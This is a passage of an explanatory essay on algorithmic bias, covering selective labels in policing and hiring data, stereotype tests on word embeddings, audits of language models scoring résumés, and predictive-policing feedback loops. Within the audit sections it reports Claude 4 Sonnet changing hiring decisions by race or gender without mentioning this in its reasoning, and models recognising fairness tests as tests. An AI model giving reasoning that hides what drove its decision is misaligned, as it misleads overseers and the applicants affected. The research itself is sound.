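Now suppose white pedestrians have the same mix of risks and the officer is prejudiced only against Black pedestrians. The model predicts 30% for white pedestrians and 20% for Black ones, although the two groups are equally risky. A police force that searched everyone whose prediction was above 25% would search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones.

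The general proof follows the same reasoning. The model's prediction equals the group's true average plus the average of whatever made the searched people look riskier than their files suggest. In the example, this extra is ten percentage points under the unbiased officer and zero under the biased one. As prejudice lowers the officer's threshold, less suspicious people enter the data and the extra shrinks or stays the same. It stays the same here if τ is below 0.1, because the officer still would not search people with a 10% risk. Rambachan and Roth also show that the result still holds when the officer makes random errors in judgement, under a fairly mild condition on how the errors are distributed.

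They claim only that if a model trained on a biased officer's searches is too harsh on Black people, a model trained on an unbiased officer's searches would be at least as harsh. They don't conclude that the first model is fair. Reversal also doesn't affect inequalities that arose before the search. If poverty had raised a group's true risk, the model would still predict a higher risk for that group.

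Giving extra weight to the kinds of people who rarely appear in the unbiased officer's data would not correct it, because the officer never searches the safer half and so there is nobody from that half to give extra weight to. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, describes this technique, which requires every person to have some chance of a positive decision (here, a search).

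Rotterdam's fraud model also learned from selective labels, since the city had investigated many of the people in its training data on suspicion.

### The same searches with a different label

Reversal depends on what the model predicts and whose files it uses. Rambachan and Roth compare three choices, and the example gives a figure for each:

| Model predicts | Training data | Unbiased officer | Biased officer | Effect of bias |
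|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People the officer searched | 30% | 20% | Reversed |
| A search | Everyone | 50% | 100% | Inherited |
| Contraband found, with unsearched people counted as innocent | Everyone | 15% | 20% | Inherited |

The middle row shows the familiar "bias in, bias out" pattern. The unbiased officer searches half the group and the biased one searches all of it, so a model trained to imitate the biased officer's decisions also learns the prejudice. Training on human decisions is common in hiring software, where the label is often whether a recruiter chose the applicant.

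In the last row, the unbiased officer finds contraband on 30% of half the group, which is 15% of the whole. The biased officer finds it on 20% of the whole group. That figure is correct, but the same officer searches white pedestrians more selectively, so their figure is 15%. The model therefore wrongly rates Black pedestrians as riskier.

Some medical models count missing test results as zero. If doctors test everyone in one group for a disease but only the most obviously ill in another, the second group will appear healthier than it is. A model trained on these records would recommend too few tests for the group that doctors already test too little.

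In hiring, prejudice usually leads to fewer labels for the disadvantaged group, but the bias can still reverse. Suppose half of a group's applicants have a 60% chance of meeting a sales target and half have an 80% chance, and the manager can tell them apart at interview. An unbiased manager who hires anyone above 50% takes them all, and a model trained on their results predicts 70% for the group. A biased manager who demands more than 70% from this group hires only the stronger half, and a model trained on those results predicts 80% for the group.

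Data from a manager who is biased against a group make the model less accurate but more favourable to that group. Conversely, if a manager sets a lower standard for a group to hire more of its members, weaker members also enter the data, and a model trained on the results becomes less favourable to the group.

Barocas and Selbst had been more worried about employers with few records of a group. Their example is a job in which successful older workers have different credentials from successful younger ones. If the company has hired few older workers, a model will mostly learn to value the younger workers' credentials. This is consistent with the mathematics of reversal, which leaves out the problems of small samples and assumes that the model can make a separate prediction for each group. In practice, if a company has hired only five people from a group, a high success rate among them is weak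 evidence. If it has hired none, the model has no results to learn from.

The type of prejudice also matters. Rambachan and Roth note that stereotypes, or judgements that are less precise for one group, may lead to different results. For the bias to reverse, the officer or manager must also know something the model doesn't. If the file recorded the suspicious behaviour, a model could predict 30% for people who showed it, whichever officer had made the searches.

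If the other features reveal race perfectly, removing race from the model changes nothing and the reversal remains. Suppose instead that nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups of pedestrians, which are equally large. The biased officer searches all 100 Black pedestrians and finds contraband on 20, and searches 50 white pedestrians and finds it on 15. A model trained on these 150 searches without race predicts a 23% chance of contraband for everyone, because 35 of the searches found some. That prediction is closer to the truth for white pedestrians than it would be with race included, but further from it for Black pedestrians.

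Between these extremes, the effect can be in either direction. A biased officer searches additional Black people, who have a low rate of contraband. If they mostly resemble white people in the data, for example because they live in the same neighbourhoods, these searches mainly lower the predictions for white people.

### A test with New York's stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police could stop and search people on the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The researchers kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and divided them into two parts.

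They trained a model on one part of the data to predict whether a search had found contraband. The model used the person's age, sex, build and race, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. They then applied it to the other part to imitate officers with different amounts of prejudice. If a person's predicted risk fell below a threshold, they treated the search as if it had never happened. To imitate a more prejudiced officer, they lowered the threshold for Black people. They always kept half of the searches, but the share of Black people among those searched ranged from 80% to 95%.

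Finally, they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons, which represented the unrecorded information. As the imaginary officers became more prejudiced, a model trained to predict contraband among searched people put fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the search itself, or trained on data that counted unsearched people as innocent, put more Black people in that half. All three results matched the theory.

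The experiment shows that reversal can occur with ordinary police data and a standard statistical model, but not how often it occurs in practice. The prejudice was artificial, and the data included only people whom real officers had chosen to search. The design may also make the reversal look larger than it would if only the treatment of Black people had changed. Because the total number of searches was fixed, searching more Black people meant searching fewer white people and selecting them more carefully, which would raise white people's predicted risk.

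### When the outcome is also biased

All of these results assume that the files correctly record the outcome of each search or hire. For searches, the assumption fails if officers plant evidence on Black people or overlook contraband on white people. The biased officer in the earlier example searches all 100 people in a group and finds contraband on 20. If the officer also plants evidence on 10 of the 80 innocent people, the files show a rate of 30%, the same as for the unbiased officer's searches, and the reversal disappears.

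The assumption is more plausible for some outcomes than others. Contraband is a physical object, and a missed loan payment is usually documented, but an arrest or a manager's rating depends much more on somebody's judgement.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines a simple version of this problem, in which an assessor wrongly labels some of one group's successes as failures. A small increase in this mislabeling can reverse a yes-or-no decision. Suppose 100 people in the group look qualified on paper and 90 of them are. If a prejudiced assessor labels 40% of the qualified people as failures, 54 of the 100 still appear as successes, and a model that predicts the majority label accepts all 100. If the assessor mislabels 50%, only 45 appear as successes, and the model rejects all 100.

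A single prejudiced manager can cause both kinds of bias. In the sales example, the manager hired only the stronger half of a group, which made the model predict too high a success rate for that group, 80%. If the same manager also records a quarter of the group's successes as failures, the prediction falls to 60%, below the 70% it would have been with an unbiased manager's files. Nobody could detect this from the files alone, because a success rate of 60% could also come from an honest manager who had hired weaker applicants.

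## What do language models learn from stereotyped text?

The hiring and policing models described so far learn from records about individuals, with labels such as a sale, an arrest or a manager's decision. A language model learns mainly from text, and its label is the next word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make the word the writer used more likely.

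Suppose "the nurse said that" comes before "she" 90 times and before "he" 10 times in a collection of text. A model that predicts this text as well as possible will give "she" a 90% chance. If 90% of real nurses are women, the model has learned a real disparity. If only 75% are, writers have exaggerated the disparity and the model has learned their exaggeration, a statistical bias. Training rewards the same prediction in both cases because it compares the model's predictions only with the text.

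The association can also affect sentences that nobody has written. The model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If "nurse" and "receptionist" tend to appear near "she", some of what the model has learned about one carries over to the other.

### A reaction-time test for words

Psychologists measure associations in people with the implicit association test, which times how fast someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted it to word vectors, also called word embeddings. Their Word-Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For a word w and two sets of comparison words, A and B, the association is

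s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs through the words in A and b through those in B. To compare two sets of words, X and Y, the test uses

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both sets

Suppose A is a list of male words and B a list of female ones. If s is 0.10 for "engineer" and 0.06 for "architect", but −0.20 for "nurse" and −0.12 for "librarian", the two averages are 0.08 and −0.16. Their difference of 0.24, divided by a standard deviation of 0.14, gives a d of about 1.7. That is a very large effect by the usual standards in psychology, but the standard deviation here describes the spread between words, not between people. The d therefore shows that the two lists of jobs separate cleanly, but does not measure how many women a model would turn down.

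Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the psychological test and reproduced its findings, according to *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020). One finding, according to *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), was that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how the team also compared the vectors with American labour statistics and found that occupations with more women lay closer to female words and names.

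A link between "nurse" and "she" partly reflects who does the job, so removing it would make the model less accurate about the present world. Labour statistics can't similarly explain why a model associates one group's names with pleasant words more than another's. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that the test for these associations mixes openly stated opinions with associations people don't intend to express, so its result doesn't measure hidden prejudice alone.

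### Where the text and the census disagree

Stereotypes about age can be checked against official statistics. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between working men and women in the US census, but women were consistently younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, the gap was 6.5 years, based on their real ages. For ordinary occupations, the researchers could compare Google's images with the census only by industry. In production and in services, women were older than men in the census every year but younger in the images.

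Text contains the same pattern. The researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", and measured how strongly the vectors of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated each one with being male and with being older. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models gave similar results. In the nurse example, text may have exaggerated a real difference, but this age difference between men and women hardly exists in the workforce as a whole.

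The researchers then asked ChatGPT (the GPT-4o mini model, in June 2024) to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience. When the same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

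These effects on the scores were small. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points out of 100, so an age gap of 1.6 years would lower a woman's score by about 0.06 points. The missing experience could matter more to a woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé and doesn't correct it, because every later reader would see a weaker record. That would be systemic discrimination, like the weaker letters of recommendation that Bohren and colleagues obtained from a language model. Newer models may write more evenly. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's gender. They found no broad difference between the letters, although some kinds of words differed and the sample was too small to rule out a modest gap.

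### Dialect as a signal

A model can also infer a person's background from the way they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) studied how language models respond to African American English and found prejudice both in their descriptions of people's character and in their decisions about jobs and crime. Models gave more favorable responses when a prompt stated a person's race than when dialect only implied it. This may be because developers had trained the models to answer carefully when race comes up, without removing the underlying associations.

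It isn't clear whether current models still do this. The largest recent experiments use names to signal race, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which reports one of them, warns that its conclusions may not transfer to dialect. Models also don't penalise every indirect signal of race. In a 2025 experiment, described below, they favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni networks of historically Black colleges.

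### Résumé experiments that point in different directions

To find out whether associations reach decisions, researchers run name-based audits on models instead of employers. Any consistent gap is then direct discrimination.

An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). They assigned work history, education, skills and names at random, and the basic prompt named only the position. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher out of 100, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did, these differences would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. The average for all Black applicants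 was only 0.07 points below the white average, so a comparison by race alone would have hidden most of these differences.

The version in the journal *PNAS Nexus* added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

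*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The study used about 6,000 real job adverts and 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical apart from a distinctively Black or white name. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the white applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers.

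No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white or male names. Some examples, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 in favour of Black names | 0.2 in favour of women |
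| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from post-training, in which developers train a model further on what counts as a good answer. On this view, models learned to prefer white and male names from the original text, post-training then pushed them too far the other way, and better methods have since brought them closer to neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates and propose the same cause. This explanation remains a hypothesis in both studies. The evidence for the initial preference for white and male names also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the two large experiments got conflicting results on which gender GPT-3.5 favours. The model had to give a score in one experiment and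 a yes or no in the other, and it received different information about the job. Either difference might have affected the results.

Some hiring software uses a model to turn the job description and each résumé into vectors, then ranks the résumés by cosine similarity. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested such models with more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a bias appeared, not how large it was. The direction of the bias is the opposite of what most tests of chatbots have found. This fits the post-training hypothesis, since training a chatbot to give fair answers need not change a separate model that produces only vectors.

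### A few details about the employer

The rest of the prompt can affect bias as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and when the task description was simple, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

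Then the researchers added a company's name and location, and a passage about its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, one of the smaller models, grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They reached 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate, and as much as 15 points with a single wording. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds.

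Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its written reasoning for those decisions.

The wording of a job advert can lower the scores that language models give to women and non-white candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models whose weights are public, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Adverts that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that stressed cooperation partly reversed the penalty. Language that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of non-white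 candidates by much more. The effects came mainly from an explicit label of the candidate's group, which an ordinary application might not contain.

### Tests of newer models

In September 2026 Vohra and Ravikiran reported a test of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, using names to signal race and gender. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked it in a group of four.

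None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring decisions, the pooled gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the data are hard to reconcile with a gap above 0.5 percentage points. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, but that could be chance given the number of comparisons. The rankings were less precise, and for loans and emergency care they can't rule out a small penalty.

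This is good evidence that large gaps aren't inevitable, but it doesn't contradict the results of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and the older models in the 2025 experiment also looked nearly neutral until the prompt described a company. Pooling results across models can also hide a difference. Gao and colleagues found a 1-point gap in favour of Black names in Qwen3.5, and a gap of that size in one model out of five would move the average by only 0.2 points.

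The experiment also shows how easily a test for bias can mislead. When the models ranked four copies of one application under names associated with different races, they declared a tie every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties on race don't show that the models were hiding a prejudice. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely recognised as tests. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places, at least as much as any race or gender effect they measured.

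Rewording the instructions changed ratings for Black names by 0.01 points when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications. The ratings had first seemed to fall by 0.32 points, but the names in that part of the experiment had appeared on different applications.

### What a stereotype test can predict

When software ranks résumés by cosine similarity, an association test comes close to measuring the decision. If a name moves a résumé's vector away from the vector for "engineer", the applicant drops in the ranking.

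A chatbot's answers depend on the prompt and post-training as well as on the associations the model has learned. A single stereotype score summarises only those associations, so it stays the same when the prompt changes. It could not have predicted both of Mistral Small's racial gaps, which were 2 points and 11 points when only the description of the employer differed. A score can also be wrong about which group is favoured. A test that finds African-American names close to unpleasant words would suggest a penalty for Black applicants, but most of the newer chatbots that Gao and colleagues tested favoured them.

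What a model has learned about groups can still affect its decisions. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in several models' internal vectors that distinguish Black from white people and women from men. When they neutralised those directions, the gaps in interview rates shrank, typically to less than 1 percentage point. The same change reduced the advantage of applicants from historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. The models were therefore using information about race. A stereotype test can reveal that a model has such information, but finding out how a given prompt makes the model use it requires testing its decisions.

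*Linguistic Triggers* measured both associations and decisions. Its association tests gave effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45, in line with the penalties for women. This shows that strong associations and unequal decisions can occur together. To show that associations predict decisions, researchers would have to find that models with stronger associations also make more unequal decisions.

Stereotype tests are more useful for deciding what to examine. Few employers would think to check whether a chatbot portrays women as younger, but the finding about age in GPT-2's vectors made this an obvious thing to look for in the résumés ChatGPT writes. The tests may also predict what a model writes better when the prompt leaves out details such as age or career, because the model then has to fill them in from what it has learned.

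### When a person has the last word

Human review can keep a biased recommendation from becoming a biased decision. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two qualified candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Each participant did this for four sets of candidates, the first without advice and the other three with recommendations that supposedly came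 from an AI system. The researchers set the bias in the recommendations themselves, basing the moderate level on real models.

For well-paid jobs, the participants followed the recommendations closely:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
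| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The results for low-paid jobs were similar. People resisted a little only when the bias was severe, and even then most went along with it. Those who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still influenced in some conditions. Participants who took an implicit association test before choosing seemed to rely about 13% less on racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

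The design probably makes people look more compliant than recruiters would be. The participants had no stake in the outcome, and because the four main candidates were equally good, following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter who can see that the recommended candidate is worse has a reason to overrule the software. But recruiters often have to choose among several people who look about equally good, and then a small bias in the recommendation can decide who gets the interview.

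## When do automated decisions distort the data they learn from?

Loans, hiring decisions and police patrols create records that developers often use to train the next version of a model. If the model's decisions affected which records exist or what they contain, the next version learns partly from the effects of those decisions. For example, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from Google searches, predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac (2016) write in *To predict and serve?* that many people blame changes to the search engine, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. Google then counted those searches as signs of illness.

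This is a feedback loop, in which a decision changes the people or data on which later decisions rest. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on such loops and sorted them into five kinds, according to what the decision changes:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be assessed | A speech assistant misunderstands non-native speakers, who stop using it, so later training data contain even fewer of them |
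| Individual | What the person is really like | A news feed shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the file records about the person | A borrower repays a loan, which raises the credit score that the next lender sees |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent money |
| Outcome | The result that the model was predicting | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

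Sampling and model loops can make data unrepresentative. The model loop is the selective labels problem repeated over time. Feature and outcome loops can make measurements more or less accurate. The individual loop can add to life's bias because earlier decisions change people, and the data may then describe those changed people correctly.

Feedback loops can increase bias or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users left if the platform didn't recommend a certain video to them, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The group that was less interested in the video shrank from 504 users to 89. In another run, both groups were equally interested, but the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error disappeared as the platform kept updating its records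 with accurate information about what people liked.

In a third run, the platform learned only from users it had shown the video. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor much longer for the other group, which seldom saw the video. A feedback loop is more likely to correct a mistake if it brings in accurate information about the people the system has misjudged.

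### An urn full of crimes

Much of the research on data feedback loops concerns predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported crimes, which residents bring to the police, from discovered crimes, which officers come across on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go. Ensign and colleagues worked out the consequences using an urn of coloured balls, a standard mathematical model of self-reinforcing processes.

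Ensign and colleagues imagine a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will go to A the next day. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so an area with 30% of the crime should get 30% of the patrols.

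Now suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because the police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A on about 60% of days and so makes about 60% of new discoveries there. On average, new balls arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so nothing pulls the share of red balls towards the correct 50%. Chance moves the share up or down at first, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and the share eventually settles.

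The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(60, 40). Its average is 60%, and about 95% of draws fall between 50% and 70%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In both cases the result depends on the starting data, and the force never learns that the areas are alike. If the officer had tossed a coin each morning to choose an area, the force would have learned this.

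If the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Let x be the share of red balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area. The chance that the next ball added is red is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of new balls that are red is always smaller than x, the share of all balls that are red, unless x is 0 or 1. When half the balls are red, 47.6% of new ones are, which is A's correct share of the crime (10/21). But when 47.6% of the balls are red, only 45.2% of new ones are, and the share keeps falling. In the long run B gets all the patrols, although it has barely more than half the crime.

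However, the long run can be very far off. If the force keeps its records forever, a rough calculation suggests that, with rates this close, B's pile of balls would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before A's share fell from half to a tenth. Predictive policing software usually trains only on recent data, which speeds up the process because A's old records expire and few new ones replace them.

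### What residents' reports change

Reported crimes weaken the loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give discovered crimes a weight of w_d and reported crimes a weight of w_r, which add up to 1. Crimes are discovered at rates d_A and d_B on visits to the two areas, and residents report them at rates r_A and r_B. The share of red balls settles where new balls arrive in the same proportions as the old ones:

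x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − κλ*)

Here λ* is A's share of all reports, r_A/(r_A + r_B), and κ compares the weight of the reports with the gap in discoveries:

κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

With rates of 10% and 11% for both kinds of record and equal weights, κ is 0.105/0.005, or 21. Area A then gets 11 − √(121 − 10), as a fraction of all patrols, which is 46.4%. The same formula gives the other results with reports:

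| Weight of discovered crimes | Area A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% (reports only) | 47.6%, the correct share |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% (no reports) | 0% |

As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports can't entirely remove the distortion, but in this example the distortion is small unless nearly all the weight is on discovered crimes. It grows when the areas differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, A should get 33.3% of patrols but gets 26.8%.

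The amount of distortion therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. People whose cars are stolen have a reason to call the police, but drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so most records of it come from officers who went looking for it.

### Throwing away some of the data

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some discovered crimes. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day becomes x(1 − x)λ_A, and that of adding a black one becomes x(1 − x)λ_B, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the two crime rates whatever x is.

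If an officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and discovers a crime every ten days in each, the records show nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves an average of 0.9 in each. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people their method was more likely to select. Reported crimes don't need this correction because, in the model, they don't depend on where the officer goes.

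A police force could use the correction without changing its software, since it only filters the data that go in. But the force would have to know how likely each area was to get a patrol. The filter also corrects only for the number of patrols, so if officers stop more people per patrol in A than in B, A will still have too many records. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports match the true crime rate, and they acknowledge that their solution may fail otherwise. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) argue more generally in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that correcting biased data seems to require knowing how the measurement is biased or judging what unbiased data would look like.

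### Drug arrests in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues built on Lum and Isaac's simulation of predictive policing in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac had compared police records of drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by applying a national health survey to an artificial population with the same make-up as the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests clustered around two areas whose residents were mostly non-white and poor. Those areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

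They then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software. The algorithm predicts crime in each place from a steady background rate, plus a temporary increase after every recorded crime, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. In 2011, it would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey data implied that both groups used drugs at about the same rate.

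The simulated patrols in this first result added nothing to the records, so there was no loop. Lum and Isaac next assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted that more and more of the city's crime would happen in the places it had already targeted.

The simulation assumed the 20% increase, so it shows that PredPol's algorithm can produce a loop but not how strong a real one would be. The map of drug use is also uncertain, since it applies national patterns to one city and places drug crimes where users live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written by Lum's organisation, defend the map by arguing that about 65% of the police incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. They also say the loop would appear even if the map were wrong,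 which is correct because the extra 20% depends only on where the algorithm sends officers.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn. In one test, they compared the area with the most police records to a randomly chosen one. The records listed 609 incidents in the first area and 7 in the second, but the survey-based estimates implied 3.69 and 2.36 drug crimes a day, so the second area should have got 39% of the patrols. When the urn counted only discovered crimes and a random 1% of its balls disappeared each day, the second area had no patrols within 1,000 simulated days. With the correction, its share came close to 39%. Filtering the data had a similar effect on PredPol's algorithm, although its predictions remained noisy.

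PredPol has a more basic objection. The company says it doesn't use arrests or drug offences at all, as *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) points out. If so, the Oakland simulation describes a use of the algorithm that the company rules out. Chouldechova and Roth noted in 2018 that most such systems were proprietary, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them learned from arrests.

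### Could the Los Angeles trial have detected a loop?

Evidence from real patrols is harder to find. A news investigation reposted by the AI Incident Database attributes the shortage of independent studies to the companies, which have not released their raw data. The Los Angeles police did take part in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* In the journal version, they disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and served as directors.

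Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose target areas for police with arrests on days when a human analyst chose them. Every day, officers in three police divisions received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to spend their spare time there. Whether the algorithm or the analyst drew the map was decided at random, and the officers didn't know which had drawn it.

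The racial makeup of arrests hardly changed. Across the three divisions, Black people made up 41.0% of the arrests of Black, Latino and white people on the analysts' days and 40.6% on the algorithm's days, while the share for Latino people went from 45.2% to 46.0%. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime on the algorithm's days were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

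The results inside the target areas are less reassuring than the overall ones because there were few arrests there. Black people made up 49% of those arrests on the analysts' days and 56% on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues compared the two kinds of day within each division and found no significant difference, but their test could easily have missed a moderate one.

The trial was also poorly suited to finding a runaway loop. The algorithm learned from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so arrests on one day had no direct effect on the next day's map. The daily switching would have hidden slower effects too. A loop builds up in the records over weeks or months, and the analysts presumably used many of the same records as the algorithm. Any distortion that patrols caused in those shared records would have affected both kinds of map.

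To detect a feedback loop, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for a long time and measure crime without relying on police data, for example by surveying victims. The Los Angeles trial instead tested whether replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's changes who gets arrested that day. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests as data or focuses on crimes where officers have more discretion.

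Another field experiment suggests that some patrols produce very little data for a feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, yet serious violent crime fell by 24% in long-term hot spots and 34% in temporary ones. If patrols prevent crime in this way, the loop can even run in the opposite direction, because reports fall where officers go and the software then sends officers elsewhere.

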